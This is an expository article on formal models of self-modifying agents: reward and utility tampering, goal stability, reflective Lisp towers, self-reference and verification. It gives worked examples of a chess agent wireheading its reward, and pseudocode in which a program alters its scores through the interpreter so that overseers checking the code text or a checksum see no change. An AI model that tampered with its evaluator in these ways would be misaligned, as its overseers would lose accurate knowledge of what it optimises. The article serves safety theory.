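# Formal models of agents that can read and rewrite their own evaluation machinery

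## What an agent's evaluator is, and what it means to read or rewrite it

A self-modifying agent is a program, or a machine under a program's control, that can change its own code while it works toward a goal. Formal models of such agents focus on the evaluator, the part of the system that scores outcomes, actions or proposed changes. An evaluator may be a function that rates finished games, a number arriving from a sensor, a suite of tests or a routine that checks proofs. In most software, the program cannot access its evaluator. These models allow that access and are used to work out what the agent will do as a result.

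The subject draws on programming-language theory, mathematical logic and the theory of rational agents. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) cites an early example from 1984, Brian Smith's language 3-LISP, in which a running program can act on a representation of its own interpreter. Jürgen Schmidhuber later described the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Since 2025, part of this theory has been implemented in coding agents that edit their own source code and keep the edits that score well.

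### The standard model

Most theory of agents begins with a loop in which, at each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns a percept. The record of these actions and percepts is the history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses the history to define an agent's policy and utility function. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action based on its history. The utility function, u, expresses the agent's goal by assigning each history a number between 0 and 1. To value a whole future, the agent adds up these numbers, multiplying each later one by a further factor γ, which is less than 1.

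A reward signal is a number the agent receives as part of its percept, or input. In reinforcement learning, the utility of a history is the last reward received. The general model also allows utility functions that ignore the reward signal.

Standard treatments define the scoring as outside the agent's control. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The chapter acknowledges that real learning systems presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but it still treats this computation as external because it defines the task. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary marks only the limit of its control. *Intelligent Agents*, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence,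 gives the reason for this rule. An agent that could adjust its performance standard could fit the standard to its own behaviour, and an agent scored on its own opinion of itself could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, is the extreme case of the separation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, so she can improve herself but also has to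 worry about changing her goals by mistake.

### A chess program that holds its own scorer

Consider a chess program that has everything it needs in one block of memory. One region holds its policy, the code that chooses moves, and another holds the board. After every turn, a scoring routine (an evaluator) reads the board and writes a reward signal into a fixed cell, 1 if the program has just won and 0 otherwise. Another line of code, the utility function, specifies what the program maximises.

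These last two can easily differ. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models a chess judge who sees the true state of play and gives an "inner reward" of 1 for a victory, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only an observed reward, r = d(ř), where ř is the judge's number and d represents whatever the agent has done to the channel. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, d returns 1 for every value of ř, so the judge still scores correctly but the scores no longer affect the observed reward. The same thing happens if the chess program overwrites the cell and leaves the scoring routine alone.

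Whether an agent gains by overwriting the cell depends on its utility function. If the function returns the last number in the cell, writing a 1 there achieves the goal perfectly. If it depends on the record of moves and gives credit only for a game won by legal play, changing the cell makes no difference. A utility function can therefore include the agent's own actions in the goal, which Everitt and colleagues regard as its main advantage over plain reward.

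The program might also change the line itself. In Everitt and colleagues' chess example, the agent submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface also lets it submit an instruction to replace its utility function with "return 1", which values every position as highly as checkmate.

Evaluators can judge proposed changes as well as games. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents the present agent as a program p and a candidate replacement as a program q. A gate V(p, q) must always halt and return 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it. The score that matters, J, may be uncomputable. For the chess program, V might test q in a hundred games against one fixed opponent, while J is strength against every possible opponent.

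### Reading, writing and copying

Self-access is an agent's ability to read its own parts, to rewrite them, or both. Reading alone can be enough for an agent to exploit its evaluator. For example, a chess program that can read its scoring routine may find that the routine never checks whether the winning move was legal, and can then get credit for a win by playing an illegal move.

Koch calls the ability to read the evaluator "representational access" and the ability to rewrite it "causal control", and gives examples of each without the other. Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights, changes them without the system needing to represent them. A person given a full map of their own neural connections would have the representation but no way to change a given synapse. Koch calls a modification reflexive only if a representation helps to select or carry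 out the change, and blind if none does. An engineer who can open the files has external access, which doesn't show what the agent itself can do.

The agent does not always have final control over what gets written. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies an agent whose code the environment can both read and write. The agent's action includes a proposed next version of its code, and the environment returns the version that will run. A chess program that shares its memory with other processes is in much the same position.

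Everitt and colleagues use a simpler model in which the agent always gets the version of itself it asks for. Each action has two parts, a move in the world and the name of the policy for the next step. An agent that wants to stay as it is names its current policy. The model uses names because if an action could contain any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies must therefore go without a name. Program texts are a natural choice for the names.

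The chess program could overwrite its move-chooser in place, or it could write a changed copy to a new file, start the copy and shut itself down. The theory mostly treats these as the same act. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) let an action determine both the agent's outward behaviour and its internal state afterwards, so leaving itself unchanged is also a choice of internal state. Demski and Garrabrant likewise treat learning, making a large improvement to oneself and building a powerful tool as a single problem of delegation. The word "successor" means whatever agent exists after a rewrite by either route.

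Editing a copy has a practical advantage because the old version remains available for comparison. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for better agents by growing an archive. Each expansion adds an edited child and keeps the parent in the archive.

### Rules, mechanisms and the criterion

"Self-modification" can mean anything from a small adjustment to a change of goal. To distinguish these cases, Koch divides a system's organisation into three parts: rules (Φ), which constrain how the system operates; mechanisms (M), which transform the rules; and a criterion (N), which selects or judges the transformations. In neural network training, the weights are rules, the optimiser is a mechanism and the loss function, which measures error, is the criterion.

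In the chess program the rules include the values it gives to pieces and, one level up, a control rule that decides how many moves ahead to search. The mechanism is a routine that adjusts the piece values after each game. The criterion is the score that decides whether an adjustment stays. Koch writes the dynamics as

(x_{t+1}, O_{t+1}) = F(x_t, O_t, W_t), with O_t = (Φ_t, M_t, N_t),

where x is the system's momentary state, O its organisation and W the outside world. Playing a move changes x and may leave O exactly as it was.

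Four regimes follow, according to the deepest part of O that changes.

- **Fixed:** nothing in O changes over the chosen timescale. The program plays out a game.
- **Local:** a lowest-level rule changes while the mechanism and the criterion hold still. The program loses and marks down the value of its bishops.
- **Structural:** a control rule or a mechanism changes under a stable criterion. The program rewrites the routine that does the marking down.
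- **Evaluative:** the criterion that served to judge changes itself changes. The program replaces its scoring routine.

The depth of a change (which part of the agent it alters) is independent of its reflexivity (whether the agent uses knowledge of itself to make it). For example, if a faulty instruction in the program happens to overwrite the scoring routine, the agent changes its evaluator without using any knowledge of itself.

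Koch finds no uncontroversial current example of the evaluative regime in an artificial system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is perhaps the nearest candidate. According to Iacob and colleagues, its predecessors kept their evaluation criterion fixed outside the improvement loop. This system replaces its learned evaluators during the search, but only when a new evaluator outperforms the current one on a fixed, held-out set of objective or human labels. Koch assigns revision under a fixed higher criterion to a lower regime, the structural one, which would include this system. The classification is less clear for the runs in which evaluators also earn credit for rejecting outputs that a replaced evaluator had accepted, because part of the replacement test then changes along with the evaluators.

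All of these attributions depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose a separate trainer adjusts the chess program's piece values overnight. The program alone is modified but does not modify itself, while the program and trainer together are in the local regime. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes the object of analysis without giving the original part any new power. The textbook rule instead draws the boundary by what the agent controls. Under that rule, once the chess program can rewrite its scorer at will, the scorer is part of the agent, and the model no longer has the external reward that was supposed to define the task.

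The two accounts classify even ordinary learning differently. For Everitt and colleagues, a learning algorithm that keeps revising its estimates does not modify its policy, because one unchanging function from histories to actions describes everything it will do. Koch would place the same algorithm in the local regime, provided the update mechanism lies inside the boundary. The disagreement is only about description, because a policy for Everitt and colleagues takes the entire past as input, while a rule for Koch is whatever constrains the system now.

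*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) divides changes differently, by component, into algorithmic, representational, architectural, substrate and metacognitive changes. Metacognitive changes include changes to the agent's rule for approving modifications. This rule is worth distinguishing from the utility function because an agent may loosen its tests for new code without changing its goal.

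### Goal stability

Goal stability is the property that later versions of the agent still act well by the first version's utility function, u₁. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the expected discounted total of u₁ over futures in which each successor acts on its own policy rather than the original one. Stability requires that, after any history the agent actually reaches, the action picked by the policy in force at step t, π_t, is worth at least as much by this measure as the action the first policy, π₁, would have picked. If π₁ was optimal, no successor can do better, so the two actions must be worth the same.

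The chess agent that sets its utility to "return 1" fails this requirement. With γ = 0.9, a constant utility of 1 gives a discounted total of 10, the maximum possible, so the agent does perfectly under its new function. But its future may be worth nothing under u₁, because the successor has no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one.

A stable agent doesn't necessarily perform well. A chess program that plays like a beginner is stable if its rewrites never make its play worse, even though it loses most of its games. A stable agent may also have a badly chosen u₁. If u₁ is "the last number in the cell", a program that fills the cell with 1s acts flawlessly by u₁ and counts as stable, even though it doesn't play chess. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their result concerns changes to the utility function and doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the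 chessboard program that produces its percepts.

A program's goal can also remain stable while its code changes. For example, the program might replace its move-chooser with a faster one that makes the same choices. Everitt and colleagues consider such rewrites potentially useful, so they prefer not to build a penalty for self-modification into the utility function.

### Proof, and four views of what keeps a goal stable

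Some designs allow a rewrite only when the agent has a proof that it is safe, so describing them takes some terms from logic. A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by one of the rules, so a simple program can check it. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still be wrong. For example, its axioms might falsely state that the scoring routine counts a stalemate as a win. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that departs from a default action only after checking a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility. Their argument that this agent does no worse than the default depends on the belief that the agent's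 theory is sound. Moser and colleagues also call a gate sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves every real improvement.

Once an agent can rewrite its evaluator, we need to know what keeps its goal stable, what assumptions each guarantee needs, and what fails without them. One view is that an agent is sufficiently protected if, like a Gödel machine, it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial under its present goal. Another holds that proof is unnecessary as long as the agent foresees the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its present utility function, since a successor with other goals would serve the present ones badly. Builders of self-improving coding agents use tests instead of proof, and keep the altered copies that do better in trials. The remaining view turns the textbook convention into a design requirement that some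 part of the evaluator stay out of the agent's reach, because, as Koch argues, any revision of a criterion needs a criterion to judge it.

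## How a program can inspect and change the interpreter that runs it

The chess program in the last section could overwrite its scoring routine. It could also leave the routine alone and change the interpreter, the program that reads the routine's text and carries it out. Changing the interpreter's rules can change what the routine returns, even if its text stays the same. In the 1980s, researchers working on the programming language Lisp found ways to give a running program access to those rules.

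### Interpreters written in their own language

An interpreter treats program text as data. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman (1988) describe the interpreter as a machine with three registers. The expression register holds the text to evaluate next. The environment register records what each name currently means. The continuation register holds the rest of the computation, which is what the program will do with the expression's value. When an interpreter evaluating 1 + score(game) reaches score(game), the environment supplies the meanings of "score" and "game", and the continuation is "add 1 to the result and carry on".

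The text of a Lisp program is a list, which is also Lisp's ordinary data structure, so an interpreter for Lisp is easy to write in Lisp. Programmers call an interpreter in the same language as the programs it runs "metacircular". (Many also call it an "evaluator", because it works out the values of expressions. Here that word keeps its earlier meaning, the part of a system that scores.)

The core of such an interpreter can be short. Smith's *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984) prints one that is 34 lines long. It passes a constant to the continuation and looks up a name in the environment. For a procedure call, it determines which procedure the call refers to and then finds the values of the arguments. If the procedure is a primitive such as addition, the interpreter performs it. Otherwise, it interprets the procedure's body in an environment where the parameter names stand for those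 values.

A metacircular interpreter for Lisp models the language accurately, but it has no connection to the Lisp process that is running, so it does not by itself give a program access to its own interpreter. Suppose a Lisp program uses a metacircular interpreter to run some other code. As Smith points out, the metacircular interpreter cannot look up a variable that the underlying interpreter has bound. Editing the metacircular interpreter also does not change how the first program runs.

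Smith's remedy is to require a causal connection between a system and its description of itself, so that a change in the process changes the description and a change in the description changes the process. His example is a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs to know what they were doing when the canoe tipped, which a general self-description can't tell them, and their conclusion has to change how they paddle. The two directions of the connection correspond to what Koch calls representational access and causal control.

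Smith adds that a program inspecting itself also needs a vantage point separate from the state it examines. Ordinary debuggers show why. A debugger reads the stack frames in which a running program keeps its state. These frames are always accurate because the program runs on them, and a user can edit them to change what the program does next. But the debugger has its own stack frames too, and its developers have to arrange carefully for these not to interfere with its work.

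### The infinite tower of 3-Lisp

Smith designed 3-Lisp, first described in his 1982 thesis, to meet all these requirements with one mechanism. A user's program runs at level 0. Its interpreter, also written in 3-Lisp, runs at level 1. Another copy of the interpreter, at level 2, runs the one at level 1, and so on without end. Each level has its own environment and continuation.

Reflective procedures distinguish this tower from a stack of ordinary metacircular interpreters. When a program calls one, its body runs one level up, as though it were part of the interpreter. The procedure receives three arguments: the unevaluated text of the call's arguments, the caller's environment and the caller's continuation. Line 18 of the 34-line interpreter makes this possible by detecting a reflective procedure and calling it directly instead of interpreting its body.

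Smith's simplest example, THREE, ignores its first two arguments and passes the number 3 to the continuation, so adding 11 to a call of THREE gives 14. Another example, QUIT, returns a value without using the continuation. As des Rivières (1984) explains in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, QUIT runs as part of the level-1 interpreter, so its return ends that interpreter and leaves the user at a prompt from level 2. Typing 2 + QUIT there ends level 2 in the same way, and the addition never takes place.

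A procedure that receives the current environment and continuation runs its body one level up. If it ran at the same level, its own execution would alter that environment and continuation, a problem that Demers and Malenfant (1995) call "introspective overlap" in *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*. In the tower, the procedure has its own environment and continuation, which the next level up maintains, so it can examine or change the caller's state while the caller is paused.

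3-Lisp gives programs wide access to their interpreter. Users can define constructs that most Lisps have to build in, such as "if", "quote" and even "lambda", which creates procedures. The designer limits this access by choosing which parts of the process the interpreter makes explicit. It "absorbs" the rest, in Smith's term, meaning that it relies on them without representing them. 3-Lisp makes environments and continuations explicit, but absorbs the memory that holds all the data structures and whatever drives the computation forward. Des Rivières adds error handling and input and output to the list of things it leaves unexplained. If a designer absorbed continuations as well, reflective procedures could no longer affect the order in which a program does things.

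### Fitting the tower into a finite machine

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but almost all the levels in the tower do the same predictable work. Des Rivières calls a level "boring" if it interprets only the interpreter's own code. A program's degree of introspection, D, is the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. An ordinary program has D = 1, while a program that calls a reflective procedure to run some of its own code at level 1 has D = 2.

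Suppose a conventional implementation, G, can run any program whose degree of introspection, D, is 1. G can run a program with D = 2 by running a copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter, which itself has D = 1, and having that copy run the program. In general, a program of degree n needs n − 1 copies between it and G. Since nobody knows n in advance, G can start by assuming it is 1 and begin again with another copy each time the assumption fails. This procedure reaches an answer for every program that needs finitely many levels and would finish on the infinite tower. A program that climbs to new levels forever is like a procedure that calls itself forever, and no implementation has to make either stop.

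Starting again is wasteful, and each extra copy slows the program down by a large factor. Des Rivières therefore has G build the state that the next level would have had if it had been running all along. G can do this because the main procedures of the 3-Lisp interpreter always call one another as their last step, which leaves no work to finish afterwards. An untouched level so always has the same continuation at the point where G needs it, and G can create that continuation then.

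The record of the infinite tower is then quite small. In des Rivières and Smith's *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, a fuller draft of the same work, it consists of the number of the highest level reached so far and a finite list of continuations for the levels below it. The record initially contains only the number 2. Moving down a level adds a continuation to the front of the list, and moving up removes one. Smith says the whole implementing program is about 50 lines long.

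Moving back down is the delicate part, because user code that has run at an upper level may have left what des Rivières calls a "time bomb", a change that takes effect much later. G cannot in general tell whether a level is free of time bombs, but it can still stop explicitly running that level, provided it returns as soon as something unusual has to happen there. This works in 3-Lisp because control can leave the interpreter's standard code only at calls to continuations and calls to reflective procedures, and G checks each of these calls.

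### Brown and the metacontinuation

Wand and Friedman wanted to explain the tower without presupposing an understanding of reflection. They separated two operations that Smith's work had conflated. Reification packages the contents of the interpreter's three registers as values that the program can handle, turning program into data. Reflection loads the registers with an expression, an environment and a continuation that the program supplies. *3-lisp*, an online guide to the language, notes that people now mostly say "reification" for what Smith's thesis called "reflection".

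The language Brown at first had no tower of interpreters. A running program could load a new expression and continuation into the registers, but it lost its old continuation because there was only one continuation register. If the new computation later reified its state, it could not return to the computation that had started it.

The version with a tower adds a fourth piece of context, the metacontinuation, which represents the state of all the interpreters above the current one. It behaves like a list of continuations, (κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …), with the nearest level first. Only the lowest interpreter is ever active. Suppose a program at level 0, with continuation κ₀, calls a reifying procedure, Brown's equivalent of a reflective procedure.

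1. The interpreter packages the text of the arguments, the environment and κ₀ as values.
2. It takes κ₁ off the front of the metacontinuation, leaving (κ₂, κ₃, …).
3. It runs the procedure's body with κ₁ as the current continuation, so the body behaves like part of the level-1 interpreter.
4. If the body calls "meaning", Brown's primitive for reflection, the interpreter puts the current continuation back on the front of the list and loads the three values the body has supplied. A lower level is now running again.
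5. If the body simply returns a value instead, the value goes to κ₁ and the computation carries on at level 1.

Wand and Friedman define the list using functions alone. If θ is a piece of code waiting for a continuation and a metacontinuation, then

meta-cons(κ, μ) = λθ. θ κ μ.

A metacontinuation is a function that accepts waiting code and runs it with the stored continuation κ and the remaining levels μ. The infinite tower is a solution of μ∞ = meta-cons(κ₀, μ∞). Here κ₀ is a standard starting continuation, a loop that reads an expression, computes its value and prints it. The program builds each level only when something reaches it.

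Brown keeps the continuations of the upper levels, which changes what programs do. Suppose a reifying procedure captures the continuation k of the level-0 loop, and the upper level evaluates cons(k(2), k(3)), where cons makes a pair. Calling k(2) prints 2 and restarts the level-0 loop, while the metacontinuation keeps the unfinished pair. If the user leaves that loop with the value foo, foo becomes the first half of the pair and k(3) starts the loop again. Leaving with bar completes the pair (foo . bar). Without a tower, k(2) would discard the unfinished pair and never return.

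Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær published Blond in 1988. According to Demers and Malenfant, it corrects a flaw in how Brown treats environments and offers a choice between two kinds of continuation. Calling a "pushy" continuation saves the current continuation, as in Brown, while calling a "jumpy" one discards it.

Brown gives programs less access than 3-Lisp does. No program can reify the metacontinuation. Wand and Friedman considered omitting the metacontinuation, but the obvious equation for the tower then has an undefined value as its only solution in every standard model of the lambda calculus, the mathematical theory of functions behind Lisp. They also kept the interpreter's text private. In 3-Lisp, a program can recover nearly all of that text, and some program could detect even a renamed variable inside the interpreter, so renaming one produces a different language.

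### Sleight and the problem of reading a moving state

Bas Steunebrink later built Sleight as a platform for self-reflective code, in particular to implement a Gödel machine. It translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine whose registers the programs can read and write. The registers include the call stack, which records unfinished procedure calls, and the values of all variables. Sleight also stores code in variables, so a running program has complete access to its own code.

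In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink describes a "reflective bungalow", a design with one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. He credits the idea to Brown and Blond. Reifying takes a state off the stack and runs the interpreter from it, while reflecting puts the current state onto the stack. Steunebrink prefers this on principle to an infinite tower of interpreters. If there were always more internal state to reify, he argues, the rules of the whole machine would be circular or have no foundation.

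Sleight's own contribution concerns when a program can inspect and change its interpreter. Steunebrink imagines a machine that may adjust any of its registers, but only at 2:00 every morning, so it cannot choose when to use its access. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave about 50 million opportunities a second.

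With such fine timing, a program can observe itself in mid-step, but observing can change what it observes. If a program reads its own call stack, for example, each reading instruction changes the stack. By default, Sleight interrupts a process before anything inspects it, so the state doesn't change during inspection. A program can also interrupt a process, keep a pointer to its state, resume it immediately and watch the state change. Steunebrink compares this to watching a live scan of one's own brain while being able to rewire it.

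A snapshot is easier to reason about, but it describes the program as it was before the reasoning began. Live inspection stays current, but it violates a common assumption of automated reasoning tools, that their data will not change while they work. An agent trying to prove something about its own running code must deal with one of these problems.

### A scoring function whose text never changes

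These mechanisms let a program change its scores while leaving the scoring code untouched. The example below adapts a design from De Volder and Steyaert's *Construction of the Reflective Tower Based on Open Implementations*. Their interpreter has a fixed core and a table of special rules. To evaluate a call, it first looks up the call's leading word in the table, and it uses the standard rule only if it finds no entry. In the adapted version, the table is a variable that code at level 1 can change.

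```
# Level 1: the interpreter
rules = {}

interpret(expr, env, k):
    if expr is a call and rules has an entry for expr.name:
        rules[expr.name](expr, env, k)
    else:
        standard_rule(expr, env, k)

# Level 0: the program
define score(game):
    if won(game) then 1 else 0

define reflective take_over(args, env, k):   # body runs at level 1
    rules["score"] = procedure(expr, env2, k2): k2(1)
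    k("done")

print score(lost_game)       # prints 0
take_over()
print score(lost_game)       # prints 1
print text_of(score)         # same text as before
```

When the program first calls score, the interpreter's table has no entry for it, so the standard rule runs the body of score. The game is lost and the result is 0. The call to take_over then reifies the program's environment and continuation and runs one level up, where the name "rules" refers to the interpreter's table. It adds an entry for score and passes "done" to k, which resumes the program where it left off. When the program calls score again, the new entry passes 1 to the call's continuation without running the body of score.

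An overseer who compared the text of the `score` function before and after the interpreter changed, or took a checksum of the memory that holds that text, would find no difference. A proof from the text that `score` returns 1 only for a won game would still be correct under the old rules, but the program no longer runs under them. Anyone who wants to establish what an agent's evaluator does therefore has to keep the interpreter fixed, or at least describe it, in addition to examining the code.

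The change has limited reach, though. If the program had stored the procedure under another name, with best = score, best(lost_game) would still return 0, because the table has no entry for "best". The interpreter's core is also unaffected. De Volder and Steyaert criticise the usual picture of the tower for suggesting that an altered interpreter goes on to interpret itself. In the implementations they knew, extensions altered only the user's code and the code of the extensions themselves.

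### When equal expressions stop being interchangeable

The expressions score(lost_game) and best(lost_game) had the same value before take_over ran, but they have different values afterwards. Programmers, compilers and proofs depend on replacing one expression with an equal one, so it matters how many such replacements remain valid once a program can inspect code.

*Scheme Equations* (Meyer, 2005) gives the usual standard for safely replacing one expression with another. Two expressions are observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other in any surrounding program, or context, never changes the observable result. In ordinary Scheme, (+ 1 2) and 3 are equivalent, so a programmer can always replace the sum with the number. In symbols, T₁ ≅ T₂ when, for every context C and every observable result V, C[T₁] produces V exactly when C[T₂] does.

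A fexpr is a procedure that receives the text of its arguments instead of their values, as a reflective procedure does. In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* (1998), Mitchell Wand studied a minimal language with variables, procedures, procedure calls, fexprs and eval, an operation that turns text back into running code. He proved that two source expressions in this language are equivalent only if they are the same expression.

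Let F be a fexpr that returns the text of its argument. F(+ 1 2) returns "(+ 1 2)" and F(3) returns "3", so F distinguishes the sum from the number. It also distinguishes any other two expressions with different texts. Wand credits this observation to Albert Meyer, who wrote *Scheme Equations*.

*Behavioral Reflection*, a short guide to the subject, concludes that full access of this kind makes local reasoning about code "utterly impossible, essentially by design". This matters for self-modifying agents even when the rewrite is as harmless as the chess program's switch to a faster move-chooser that makes the same choices. If other parts of the program can read the move-chooser's text, one of them may behave differently after the swap. The claim that a successor "does the same thing" is then incomplete without a list of the contexts in which it holds.

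However, the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Meyer had noticed that quotation, Lisp's standard way of treating code as data, need not have this effect. The position of each quotation is fixed before the program starts, so a preprocessor can replace every quoted expression with instructions for building the same list out of individual symbols. After that, no context in the running language can turn an arbitrary expression into text. The effect comes from deciding during the run which expressions to treat as text.

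*Explicit evaluation* (2013) offers a more general reply, based on a system called vau calculus. Wand's language runs every expression unless something marks it as data. Vau calculus reverses the default, so that an expression is inert data until an explicit instruction, [eval T e], says to compute the value of T in environment e. As pieces of text, (+ 1 2) and 3 still differ. But if e₀ is the standard environment, in which + means addition, then

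[eval (+ 1 2) e₀] ≅ [eval 3 e₀],

and no context can separate the two sides, because nothing outside an eval instruction can prevent it from being carried out. The calculus also contains the ordinary lambda calculus, in the form that computes arguments before calling a procedure, as the part left over when symbols and lists are removed.

Wand's theorem still holds, and *Explicit evaluation* accepts that equivalence between source texts remains trivial in vau calculus too. The calculus does recover a set of equations about running code, each with its environment written into it. The environment is an assumption that someone has to check, and so are the rules for eval, which no program in the calculus can alter. The program with the scoring function broke the assumption about eval when it edited its interpreter's table.

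Useful equations therefore hold again when a language limits what programs can inspect or change. Brown keeps its interpreter's text private, and De Volder and Steyaert allow changes only through the parameters of a fixed core. Widely used languages are more restrictive. *Behavioral Reflection* mentions Ruby as an example of a very limited form of reflection, in which a program can alter classes and decide how to handle calls to methods that don't exist.

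### Where practical towers stop

Des Rivières points out that finite towers of interpreters are common. A BASIC program runs on an interpreter in machine code, which may run on an emulator in microcode, which runs on hardware. The tower ends at the hardware, where there is no further program to inspect. From inside 3-Lisp, every level has another above it, but none of these levels performs an addition itself. Each one passes the operation up to the interpreter that runs it, and in practice the implementation G, which is not part of the tower, does the addition.

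The other systems have a similar stopping point. Brown's interpreter is a Scheme program, and Brown programs cannot reify the Scheme system beneath it. A process in Sleight can damage its own code badly enough to disable itself, but Steunebrink says it cannot crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink holds that any tower built in practice must end in a black-box interpreter whose internal state the program cannot reify. Whether every self-modifying system must have some fixed part is a separate question. A fixed interpreter also does not by itself protect a scoring function, since take_over changed the scores without altering the fixed interpreter.

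## What can be proved about programs that rewrite their own code

The take_over procedure changed a score by changing the interpreter without changing the program's text. Most self-modifying programs run on a fixed processor and overwrite their own instructions in memory, so a proof about one has to describe code that changes as it runs. Such proofs exist for real machine code, and they depend on a few assumptions that matter for any agent that rewrites itself.

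### Instructions as data

Ordinary computers keep instructions and data in the same memory. An instruction is stored as a number, so a program can read it, add to it or overwrite it. *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (Elgot and Robinson, 1982; reprint of a 1964 paper) gives an early formal model of such a computer. It treats an instruction as a mapping from machine states to machine states. The state includes the memory that holds the program, so overwriting an instruction is the same kind of step as overwriting data.

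Elgot and Robinson also proved that self-modification can make programs more powerful. Their theorems concern "finitely determined" instructions, each of which, roughly, involves only a fixed, finite set of memory cells. If they cannot be modified, ten such instructions can reach only the cells they name. If the program can add 1 to the address inside an instruction, the same ten can work through a list of any length. Many later machine models achieve this with fixed code by letting an instruction take its address from a data cell.

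Whether self-modification adds power depends on what the instructions can already do. In *On Self-Modifying Programs*, Reiter (1972) showed how to turn a self-modifying program schema (an outline of a program's flow of control) into an equivalent fixed one, but certain programs that grow as they run had no fixed equivalent.

Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey studied self-modifying malware in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs* (2009). Malware often hides its real code until it runs, so it is unclear whether "the program" is the visible code or the hidden code. The paper defines the meaning of self-modifying programs with an operational semantics, a set of rules for how each step changes the machine's state. It then shows how to convert them into programs that never modify themselves.

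A fixed interpreter can run a self-modifying program by storing it in a table and changing only the table. Self-modifying programs can therefore compute only what ordinary programs can, and the usual mathematics applies to them. Verification gets no easier, though, because a proof about the interpreter has to cover everything the table might come to contain.

### How a program can use its own description

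An agent that reasons about its own rewrites needs a description of itself, and the Gödel machine starts out with one. This can look impossible. If a program contained a complete copy of its text, the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The following two lines of Python avoid the problem:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Running the two-line program prints exactly the same two lines. The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap, %r, where the template itself belongs. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single per cent sign. The second line uses the template twice, as the text to print and as the quoted string that fills the gap.

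In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds a self-printing program in 1#, a language whose programs and data are both strings of the symbols 1 and #. A program named diag takes a string x and returns instructions for writing x, followed by x itself. Running diag on its own text gives a program, self, which consists of instructions for writing diag, followed by diag. When self runs, its first part writes the text of diag. Its second part, diag, then runs on that text and so returns the text of self.

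Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, extends this from printing to any computation. Write φ_p(x) for the output of program p on input x. For every program p with two inputs, there is a program q* such that, for every input r,

φ_{q*}(r) = φ_p(q*, r).

In other words, q* does what p would do if p were given the text of q* as an extra input. If p takes a chess program's text and returns a copy that searches one move deeper, q* writes out an altered version of itself. One of Moss's exercises is to find an infinite series of different programs, each of which writes the next.

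According to Moschovakis in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene gave the proof in two lines at the end of a section. Slides by Moschovakis set it out in modern notation as follows.

1. Let S(e, y) be the text of program e with its first input fixed at y, so that φ_{S(e,y)}(r) = φ_e(y, r). A simple program can compute S.
2. Let e₀ be a program that takes inputs t and r, computes S(t, t), and runs p on S(t, t) and r.
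3. Let q* = S(e₀, e₀). Then φ_{q*}(r) = φ_{e₀}(e₀, r) = φ_p(S(e₀, e₀), r) = φ_p(q*, r).

There is no infinite regress because q* contains only the text of e₀ and computes its own full text when it needs it.

This kind of self-description gives the program's original text, which may not make the program's behaviour obvious. If the program has since overwritten some of its instructions, the description is out of date, and the program has to read its memory to get its current text.

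### Putting the code inside the proof

Program proofs often use Hoare triples, written {P} c {Q}. In its basic form, a triple means that if condition P holds when the code c starts, condition Q holds if and when c finishes. A verifier proves a triple for each instruction and chains the triples together. P and Q describe the data but not c, which is a fixed text. If one instruction overwrites another, the triple for the old instruction remains true, but that instruction is no longer in memory.

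Automatic tools have a similar difficulty, since standard ones rely on a control-flow graph, a map of which instructions can follow which. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* points out that no such graph is available for a program that can modify its own code.

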